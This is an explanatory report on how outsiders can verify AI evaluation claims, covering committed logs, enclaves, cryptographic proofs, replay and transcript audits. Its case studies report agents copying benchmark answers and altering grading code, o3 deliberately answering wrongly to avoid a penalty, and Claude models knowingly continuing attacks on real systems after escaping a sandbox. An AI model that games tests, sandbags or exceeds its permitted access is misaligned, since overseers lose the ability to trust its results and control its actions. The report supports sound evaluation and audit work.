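A developer can let critics check part of a secret test. For each of the 600 items, the developer joins the request, the reply, the verdict and a new random salt, then hashes the result. It combines the 600 hashes in a Merkle tree and logs the root. It also publishes the list of 600 verdicts, without requests or replies, so that anyone can count the twelve times the model complied.

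Critics then ask to see 50 items. For each one, the developer reveals the contents, the salt, and up to ten hashes that connect the item to the root. These hashes total at most 320 bytes per item, or 16 kilobytes for all 50. Critics can then recompute the root and judge whether each verdict fits the reply, while the other 550 items stay secret.

Each item needs its own salt because many replies will be stock refusals and some requests may resemble published ones. If all items shared a salt, anyone who had seen one opened item could guess others and confirm the guesses. The item hashes in Every Eval Ever have no salt because they are meant to identify the same item in different tests, so they would be unsuitable for a secret test set.

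The developer must not choose the 50 items, because it could avoid the false verdicts. A critic who chose them could request all twelve compliances and publish the worst. A randomness beacon can select them fairly, as long as the draw happens after the root is in the log. The developer might still refuse to open an awkward item, so readers could agree in advance to count every refusal as a compliance.

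Partial opening exposes large lies much more reliably than small ones. Suppose the model complied with 60 requests and the developer marked 48 of them as refusals. A random draw of 50 items has about a 99% chance of including at least one false verdict. It would contain four on average, too many to explain as an honest grader's occasional mistakes. If the developer hid only five compliances, the same draw would have about a 35% chance of including any of them, and critics would have to open about 270 items to raise that chance to 95%.

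The 50 items also give only a rough idea of whether the requests were too easy, and they cannot show that the tested model wrote the replies. If every critic could demand a different 50, twelve critics could use up the set. Making one public draw per test would avoid this, though the developer would still have to replace the 50 opened items before testing its next model.

The developer could also redact particular fields. If it hashes each request, reply and verdict separately, it can reveal the 588 replies marked as refusals and withhold the twelve it admits are harmful. A critic who suspects an undercount loses little, because she needs to read the 588, and the developer can hardly argue that replies it calls refusals are too dangerous to publish. But she cannot judge how dangerous the twelve are, and if the developer also withholds the requests, she may not recognise a disguised answer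 among the 588.

### Sealed deposits and tiered access

A developer that cannot yet reveal any items can encrypt the whole record, deposit it with an archive, and split the key among five custodians so that any three can open the file together. They might do so when the developer retires the test set, or earlier if a court orders it. The developer also logs a commitment to the unencrypted record, because some encryption methods would otherwise let it prepare two keys that decrypt the same file to different texts.

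Until the file is released, a critic can check only its size and deposit date. It might contain 600 transcripts or random characters. A custodian could inspect it at deposit and confirm the count, but the critic would then have to trust the custodian. By the time the critic can read the transcripts, customers may have relied on the claim for years, and the developer may have withdrawn the model, making a new test impossible. The deposit may still deter fabrication, because the developer knows that somebody will eventually read the file. Delayed release is less suitable for transcripts containing instructions that remain dangerous indefinitely.

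*Tiered access* lets some people read the record immediately. The AAIMES Network distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who need to know about weaknesses to fix them. In the refusal test, the public might see the settings and verdicts, while a regulator reads all 600 transcripts. The regulator can check its copy against the root in the public log, so the developer cannot secretly give it a more flattering version. The regulator can then log a signed statement that it also counted 12.

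The public still cannot tell how carefully the regulator read the transcripts or whether it chose to overlook a problem. A critic who distrusts both the regulator and the developer therefore gains little. If she gets access herself, she will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement. She might count 60 compliances but be unable to publish the evidence, and the claim would still not be contestable. The agreement should therefore let her reveal individual items that show a verdict was wrong, with dangerous passages removed. If the developer hashed the items separately, she could reveal them without exposing the rest of the test.

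## Proving that a logged score came from the deployed model

Even if the developer releases all 600 requests and replies from its refusal test, readers cannot tell which model wrote the replies. To rely on the claim that the model complied with 12 of 600 harmful requests, a customer needs evidence that a particular set of weights produced the logged replies and that the same weights answer the customer's own requests. Using the same model name in the log entry and on the developer's price list does not prove either one.

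### Hosted models that differ from their labels

Most customers use a model through an *API*, a connection to the provider's servers, and never receive its weights. The provider can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this *model substitution*. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy or another company's model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to cut costs, such as skipping some of the model's layers, shortening its reasoning or reusing an old reply to a similar request.

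*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a statistical test to compare replies from 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models, with replies from the weights that Meta released. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of replies. Compression, fine-tuning or a watermark could each cause such a difference, so the test does not show that those providers had swapped in another model.

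Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models more cheaply or in countries where the official service is unavailable. Endpoints from these resellers appear in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which asks a model set questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

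Safety results also differed. Under one method of disguising harmful requests, replies from the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the three resellers scored about 0.67 or 0.68. A researcher who ran a refusal test through a reseller would have overestimated the official model's safety.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on endpoints whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be expected to fail by chance. But some mismatches pointed to a larger model than the one advertised, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. The audit also covered resellers, not developers.

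A determined provider could avoid detection. Cai and colleagues describe one that recognises benchmark questions and sends them to the genuine model, while ordinary customers get the cheap one. Our developer wrote the 600 requests, so it could easily do the same with them. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell compressed models' replies from the originals', but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

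Outside tests can also harm honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own standing instructions, software and sampling settings, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares the service with a single reference version may therefore mistake an ordinary difference in settings for a substituted model. A wrongly accused developer has little defence without evidence from the machine that ran the model.

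### Running the test in sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, can supply such evidence. It is a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's owner. The chip uses a secret key to sign an *attestation*, a statement of which software and data the enclave contains. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that uses enclaves to establish both links.

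The developer may first need a smaller copy of its model, because enclaves have limited memory. An enclave starts from public software, creates an encryption key and attests to both. After checking the attestation, the developer encrypts its model with that key and sends it to the enclave. The enclave *quantises* the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. It then hashes the original and the smaller copy, and publishes an attestation that links the two hashes.

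For the audit, a fresh enclave receives the encrypted model from the developer and the encrypted test from an auditor. Neither party sees the other's secret, which solves much of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe. The enclave sends the 600 requests to the model, runs the grading code and outputs a single result, such as "12 of 600". An attestation ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the requests. The enclave publishes the attestation in a transparency log, where inclusion and consistency proofs protect it.

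Another enclave serves customers. It downloads the attestations from the log, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash differs from the expected one. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. She can compare this attestation with the log entry herself.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits per weight on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the tests on ordinary hardware.

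| Measure | Enclave, 4-bit model | Ordinary CPU, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers to exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that running the model on an ordinary CPU costs 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU. At the same prices, running it in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The enclave roughly doubles the CPU price, and the rest of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

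If the 600 requests and replies average 250 tokens each, they total 150,000 tokens. The enclave would take about 23 hours to process them and cost $8.70, while the GPU would take 12 minutes and cost 18 cents. A developer can easily afford $8.70 for one test, but could hardly pay 48 times the usual price to answer every customer.

GPUs with built-in enclaves should reduce the overhead, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to be perhaps five times. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that such GPUs could not yet protect a computation spread over several of them, as the largest models require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Some enclave services are already commercial. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs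 a language model in an enclave and publishes the versions of the model and its instructions that it has approved.

The protocol lets the developer serve customers the full model while citing an audit of the quantised copy. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% in the prototype differ by only one reply in 500, but with samples of this size the true difference could be nearly two percentage points, which could almost double the rate. Accuracy on exam questions fell by more than seven points, partly because the model also had less room for text in the enclave. The developer should therefore audit the version it intends to serve.

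Critics also learn very little from a single aggregate result. They cannot read the transcripts, and if the audit code is secret, they cannot tell what it did. Code that printed "12" without sending the model a request would receive an equally valid attestation. In the protocol, a regulator agrees on the code with the auditor beforehand, so readers must trust that the regulator checked it. The developer could reduce the need for this trust by having the enclave also publish the root of a Merkle tree of all 600 items. Critics could then ask to open a random sample.

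Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications attests to each one separately. Each applicant's record links the original submission, the text the model received, the scoring rules and the output. Bicakci stresses that the record shows which system processed which input, but not whether the score was fair.

### Trusting the hardware maker

An attestation is only as reliable as the company that makes the hardware, which in the prototype is Amazon. A critic may be reluctant to trust a hardware maker that also sells services to the developer or owns part of it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But this puts the weights and the test in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could leak them.

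The problem is harder between rival states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that security features built into chips could eventually verify claims with the smallest margin of error. But they note that technical problems remain unsolved and that some states will not trust some suppliers. They recommend combining several independent methods, including whistleblower protection programmes and devices that monitor traffic between chips.

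Petrie and colleagues instead propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor whose design anyone can examine. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its signing key. They believe some version of this is feasible, but early versions might have to compromise on security.

Researchers published physical attacks on enclave hardware in 2025. Such an attack can leave readers unable to tell a genuine attestation from a forged one, though it does not prove any earlier attestation false. Each attestation identifies the software that the enclave started with, so readers can reject versions with known flaws, but this also discards genuine results from those versions.

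A public log can help preserve trust in some attestations made before a flaw was published. If a witness countersigned a checkpoint covering the developer's attestation in 2024, nobody could have forged the attestation with a key stolen in 2026. The date is less reassuring if the developer might have known about the flaw before researchers published it. The attestation is also less reassuring if the developer kept the enclave in its own building, where it could have attacked the machine directly. On a cloud provider's machine, it would have needed help.

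If readers still doubt the attestation, an honest developer has to repeat the test on repaired hardware, which it can do only if it kept the old model and the requests. The critic only has to cite the published attack, so the true claim is now easier to discredit.

### Proving replies with cryptography

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs or relying on trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use such proofs in an evaluation.

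The developer converts the model into a *circuit*, a long list of arithmetic conditions that every correct run must satisfy. It publishes H(W), a hash of the weights W, and then runs the test as usual. For each request x and reply y, it computes a proof that weights with the hash H(W) turn x into y. Anyone can check the proof with a small public key, without seeing W.

The developer can publish all 600 proofs with the replies, so that readers can apply the grading rule themselves. Alternatively, it can produce one further proof that all 600 are valid and that the grading rule gives a total of 12. The second option keeps the replies secret, but critics again see only a total. It also works only if software does the grading, because no circuit can represent a person's judgement. If the grader is an AI model, the proof would have to cover that model too.

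The same method can link the tested model to the deployed one. South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the customer gets the reply at once and the proof later. To save money, the developer can produce a proof only when a customer doubts a reply and asks for proof that weights with the hash H(W) produced it. A developer that used another model would be unable to provide that proof.

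A successful answer to a challenge verifies only the challenged reply, but random challenges can reveal whether the developer has been substituting another model more widely. If the developer secretly uses another model for one reply in ten, 30 random challenges have about a 96% chance of catching at least one substituted reply. This works only if the developer cannot predict which replies customers will challenge.

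In 2024 the method was far too slow for the models people use. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, about 32,000 times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B. Each proof took 46 minutes and covered one token. At that speed, proofs for 150,000 tokens would have taken one machine 13 years.

### The cost of proofs by late 2026

Zero-knowledge proofs have since improved quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and concludes that such proofs were impractical for production. In April 2026, Bicakci still called them prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Two systems described in November 2026 have made that judgement outdated.

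*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. This is only loosely comparable with earlier systems because the hardware and the guarantees differ. At public GPU prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents. If shorter texts cost the same per token, the developer could prove its whole refusal test in about an hour for $2.34. The 30 random challenges would cost about $2, even if each reply were 4,096 tokens long.

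Sable has low overhead, but it is seriously limited because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that a developer would leak its secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. The system is therefore meant for open models. The proofs are also large, at about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check.

Anthropic's FlashProve system does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. It processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in passages of 1,024 tokens. But by default, each proof confirms only one token of the reply. An optional setting covers every token but accepts any that meets a looser standard. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary service takes to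 read the same text.

These gains depend on GPUs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used 32 CPU threads to prove runs of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on texts of only 16 tokens. Proving took an average of 104 seconds for the smallest version and 526 seconds for the largest.

Sable and FlashProve also prove a slightly different computation from the one an ordinary service runs. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, called *floating-point* numbers. These calculations are awkward to prove, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. In one of Solberg's tests, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the versions' scores on exam questions and mathematics problems were within 1.7 percentage points of each other. Even so, their replies would soon differ, so the developer would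 have to run the refusal test on the whole-number version and serve that version to customers.

Song proposes to leave the ordinary service unchanged and prove only random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding. This weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply without failing the check. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires more than six times as many samples. Song is an independent researcher and has tested the complete prover mainly on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds of GPU time.

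*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work further by committing to all the intermediate values of a run and then opening only some of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof in an older system. But each opening reveals some of the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model may not accept.

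### Replaying the test

Anyone who can run the same model on the same requests and get exactly the same replies can check the record without special hardware or advanced cryptography. In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a scheme based on such a replay. Tang compares AI models with operating systems, for which it is now normal to publish a hash of every component. By contrast, the name "Model 4.5" may refer to different systems at different times.

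Under Tang's scheme, the developer includes a hash in the name of every version it deploys, and runs that version so that others can later reproduce its replies. It conducts the tests for its system card inside an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. It also deposits a sealed copy of the deployed system, to be released when a condition fixed in advance is met, such as openly available models exceeding the system on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then hash the released system, compare the hash with the name customers saw, and replay the 600 requests. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could confirm individual replies.

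The scheme fixes two weaknesses of Attestable Audits. It keeps transcripts instead of a single total, and it allows a later check by replay that does not depend on the hardware maker. If researchers have broken the enclave by then, an honest developer can still show that its weights produce the logged replies. Customers who kept their own replies, the model's hash and the settings could check those replies too.

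The main drawback is that the release might come years after customers relied on the claim. People may also disagree about whether open models have caught up on every risk, and a developer may refuse to promise to give away a valuable model. A regulator with access to the weights could replay the test sooner, but the public would have to trust the regulator's report.

Replay is also technically difficult because floating-point arithmetic can give different answers when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice will round back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Solberg notes that the order can depend on the software and on how many requests the machine handles at once. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change the calculation behind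 a reply.

Usually the difference is too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks. Every later token may then also differ. If two runs diverge at one token in a thousand, a reply of 250 tokens has about a 22% chance of changing. About 130 of the 600 replies would then fail an exact comparison even though nobody had cheated.

Engineers can fix the order of operations, though this usually slows the model down. Solberg's whole-number model removes the problem because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order. It also derives its random choices from a known starting value, or *seed*, so a second run repeats them. DiFR and similar methods rerun a request with the same seed and allow small differences. All of these methods require the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and Song points out that customers of a closed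 model do not have them.

Exact replay would remove the main obstacle to using PeerReview's method on AI evaluations. A critic who reran the evaluation with the same weights, software and settings could then prove the record wrong with a single different reply.

### Choosing between the three routes

| Route | Who must be trusted | Overhead | Largest model shown | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
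| Enclave | The hardware maker, and anyone with physical access to the machine | About 48 times the price of a GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype; they expect about 5 times with suitable GPUs | 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits each | The weights from the auditor, and the test from the developer |
| Cryptographic proof | Nobody, if the cryptography and the software are sound | 41 to 50 times the computing time in Sable; 71 to 93 times the reading time in FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters in FlashProve; 32 billion in Sable | The weights in FlashProve, but not in Sable; the developer sees the test |
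| Exact replay | Whoever holds the weights, until they become public | One more run, plus any speed or accuracy lost by making it exact | 32 billion parameters, in Solberg's whole-number version | Nothing from the person who replays the test |

A developer with an open model can rely on replay, because critics already have the weights and need only the settings and the seed. If both the model and the test are secret, an enclave is the most practical choice, since a developer that computes its own proofs has to see the test requests. Proofs suit a closed model whose developer is allowed to see the test, especially if critics distrust the hardware makers.

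On all three routes, the published hash has to cover more than the weights, because a developer could run the refusal test with strict hidden instructions and a safety filter, then serve the same weights without either. Song's commitment therefore also covers the hidden instructions, the number formats and the rule for choosing tokens.

Developers often adjust their instructions and filters. If a single hash covered these and the model's weights, each adjustment would produce a new hash with no matching test result, and an honest developer that corrected a spelling mistake would appear to be serving an untested system. The developer could avoid this by publishing a separate hash for each component and logging every change. Readers could then see that the tested weights were still in use, and ask for a new test only when the instructions or the filter had changed in a way that might affect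 refusals.

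## What readers of evaluation records have found, and what checking costs

Even proof that a particular model wrote the 600 replies would not show that the developer scored them correctly, so someone still has to read them. Researchers, volunteers and AI companies have done this for a number of evaluations, and their findings show what kinds of error occur and roughly what it takes to find them.

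### Scores that are too high or too low

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's score is not credible until someone has analysed the transcripts behind it. Most agent benchmarks report only whether the final result was right. Anyone who relies on such a score assumes that it reflects what the agent can do, that the agent would perform similarly in real use, and that it would do so safely. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks and compared what they found with reports from evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the independent organisation METR. For each assumption, they found tests in which it failed.

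Some scores were too high. Web-browsing agents that were supposed to research factual questions found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Coding agents searched a project's history for the later version in which a programmer had fixed the bug. Other agents altered the code that graded them.

Other scores were too low. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's capability on HCAST, a set of software tasks, by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's capability by 17%. Researchers at Transluce, which makes tools for reading transcripts, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. In some runs, OpenAI's o3 deliberately gave wrong answers to science questions because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

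Errors that lower a model's score help its developer claim that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack. A critic who sees only the score can't tell whether the model lacked the skill, lacked a software package, or refused to try. The UK institute found that it had underestimated some models because they refused to try.

Even an accurate score can leave out behaviour that matters. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of the project. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used test of how well AI systems fix real software bugs.

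Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read transcripts, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable. They take the cost of reading more seriously, because long transcripts require AI readers whose judgements somebody must check. They respond that a model can recognise a particular behaviour in a finished transcript more easily than it can carry out the task, and that people learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from extra runs. This is plausible, but they do not estimate what either option would cost, and several of them work for organisations that make transcript-reading tools.

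### The airline test with 25 faulty tasks

Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent answers a simulated customer, looks up bookings and follows an airline's written policy. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 20.8% on pass^5, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or on which more capable agents did relatively badly. They used these tasks to write instructions for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received the transcript, the agent's answer and the expected answer, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark had caused the failure. People then checked each task.

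They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On the 25 sound tasks, the average pass^5 rose to 40.0%, so the original figure had understated performance by nearly half. The two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

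The corrected figure may be somewhat too high. Kirgis and colleagues started with low-scoring tasks, and their AI readers looked only at failed runs, so the search could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. However, a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the new list. This overlap makes the main finding more credible, although the two teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

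The transcripts also revealed a difference that the benchmark did not measure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their pass^5 scores were similar. An airline that compared only those scores would have considered the two models equally suitable.

### Claims that readers reopened

A critic can do a similar check for free in their spare time. The makers of IQuest-Coder, an open coding model, published the transcripts of its run on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with human-reviewed tasks. Volunteers found that the agent had looked up future versions of the code that contained the fixes. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News explained that the makers had left each project's history in the test folder. The discussion took place a few days after someone first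 posted the model there. The volunteers had a head start because another group had reported the same loophole in SWE-bench in 2025.

The readers established that the agent had copied fixes, but the effect on its score is less clear. *IQuest Coder*, a listing on the new-products site Product Hunt, gives the score as 76.2%, but readers cannot tell from that number alone how many of the successes were genuine. Publishing the transcripts may have protected the makers' reputation, because one commenter cited it as a reason to assume an honest oversight.

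The evidence in the April 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 included Meta's own fine print as well as transcripts. Meta's Maverick model had scored highly on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, researchers then noticed in the fine print that the leaderboard had tested an experimental version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the public one. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, responded within two days of the model's release. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), announced the release of more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

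The comparisons included the prompts, the replies and the users' votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below older models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to FeedBagel's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

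Meta's own documentation showed that the version on the leaderboard was not the public one, and the released replies suggested why voters liked the experimental version. Finding out how the public version compared required new votes. LMArena chose to release the comparisons after people complained, but a critic cannot count on that in the next dispute. If the leaderboard entry had named the exact version, nobody would have needed to search Meta's documentation for it.

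Anthropic conducted the largest of these reviews on its own cybersecurity transcripts. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, and two days later Anthropic began searching for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations.

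The instructions for these tests told the models that they had no internet access, and both Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular believed this. The transcripts showed that the models did have access. They also showed how the models reasoned, which a score would not. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. In another, an unreleased research model reached the same conclusion and stopped.

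The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions either. A person who spent four minutes on each transcript would have needed 9,400 hours to read them all. The reviewers almost certainly used software for most of the work, and they could search quickly because they knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

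Outsiders could not repeat the search because Anthropic withheld all but one of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. It promised to publish that one with light redactions. It was also discussing an independent review in which METR would see all the transcripts. The admission is fairly credible because it embarrassed the company, but until someone else reads the transcripts, sceptics have only Anthropic's word that the search missed no other incidents.

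### Reusing published results

Public records also let people investigate questions that the original testers did not consider. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used item-by-item results that others had published to make 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they differed in which questions they answered correctly.

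Singh then audited 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None included item-by-item results for the tasks it was based on, and five gave too little information to assess numerically. The sample is small, and Singh did not conclude that any of the claims was false.

In a smaller experiment, Singh kept a model's replies the same and changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from each one. Measured accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a developer publishes the model's replies, a critic who suspects the extraction rule is faulty can rescore them without running the model again.

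None of this work directly tests whether access to records such as transcripts makes disputes about AI shorter, cheaper or more likely to end correctly. Kirgis and colleagues count faulty tasks, and Singh counts missing evidence. The individual cases are also a biased sample, because readers who find nothing wrong rarely get news coverage. A direct test would compare similar disputes with and without records.

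### The dispute over DeepSeek

The argument over the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows what can happen when outsiders lack part of the record. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

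CAISI's 69-page report named the public tests it used, such as SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI also used private tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. CAISI had built the private tests with universities and other federal agencies. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece" and objected that outsiders could not reproduce or verify the private tests.

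Hartford openly makes models without safeguards, so he is not a neutral critic. He also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, and asked why Llama and Mistral were missing. He was only partly right, because one of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public. But a reader can't dismiss his complaint about the private tests by pointing to his motives. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the public tests, but a critic can't check a private test without the questions and the replies.

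CAISI's next evaluation was open to the same argument. NIST reports that DeepSeek V4, which CAISI tested in 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the nine benchmarks used hidden questions, and CAISI built one of the two. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the model did worse in CAISI's tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. Without transcripts from both CAISI and DeepSeek, readers cannot tell how much of that difference comes from the questions, the settings or the grading.

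CAISI could keep most of its questions secret and still log a commitment to its private tests and transcripts, then reveal a random sample. That would address the complaint that outsiders can verify nothing, but not Hartford's other objections, which are mainly about the government's motives and how it presented the results.

### The price of a spot check

Suppose a critic can read all 600 transcripts from the refusal test, and the grader wrongly marked six harmful replies as refusals. The true number of harmful replies is then 18, not 12. That is exactly 3% of the transcripts, so the developer missed its target of less than 3%. If the critic reads b transcripts chosen at random from n, of which f contain errors, the chance that she misses every error is C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b), where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b transcripts from n.

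A reader who checks 30 transcripts has about a 27% chance of finding at least one error. To raise that chance to 95%, she has to read 235.

| Mis-scored transcripts among 600 | Chance of finding one by reading 30 | Chance of finding one by reading 100 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% | 570 |
| 6 | 27% | 67% | 235 |
| 30 | 79% | More than 99% | 56 |

If each transcript takes four minutes and a reader's time costs $60 an hour, reading 30 takes two hours and costs $120, while reading 235 takes nearly 16 hours and costs $940. A public record lets people share this work. If ten critics each read 30 transcripts chosen at random, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of them finds an error, and each would spend two hours.

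Finding one error would show that the grading was imperfect, but it would raise the count only from 12 to 13. To prove that the developer missed its target, the critic must find all six errors. They could be anywhere among the 588 replies marked as refusals, so she may have to read nearly all of them, which would take about 39 hours and cost $2,350. However, one or two errors might embarrass the developer into regrading everything.

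Reading transcripts at random is almost useless for finding very rare events. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, of which six were relevant. A reader would need to examine about 55,000 of those transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one relevant run. Agent transcripts also take much longer to read than short refusals. A million-token transcript contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

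Item-by-item results can also reduce the number of questions a new test needs. Suppose a developer serves a compressed copy of its model, and someone wants to show that the copy's accuracy is within two percentage points of the original's. Singh calculates that this typically takes about 1,855 questions if the tester compares the two models' results question by question, but about 7,722 if she treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Both figures assume that the models are equally accurate. The tester can use the question-by-question method only if the developer has published the original model's result for each question.

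### Hiding errors among true entries

A developer can make a spot check less likely to find errors without falsifying anything further. Suppose it adds 5,400 easy requests to the test, the model refuses them all, and the grader marks every refusal correctly. The log then holds 6,000 transcripts, including the same six errors. A critic who reads 30 has a 3% chance of finding an error, and she would have to read about 2,360 for a 95% chance. The extra requests also cut the reported compliance rate from 2% to 0.2%.

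Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analyse how much a reader should trust a whole AI-written document after checking some of its claims and finding no mistake. The mathematics is the same for a log. If p is the reader's initial belief that the document is free of errors, and q is the chance that a document with errors passes the check, her belief after a pass should be p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q).

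They tested the formula on collections of claims from FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset whose correct labels are known. Each unreliable collection contained two false or unsupported claims, and a simulated reader checked five claims at random. Unreliable collections of 10 claims passed 22% of the time. Adding true claims to bring the total to 80 raised the pass rate to 88%. If half of all collections were reliable to begin with, a pass raised the reader's confidence that a collection was reliable from 50% to 82% when it had 10 claims, but only to 53% when it had 80.

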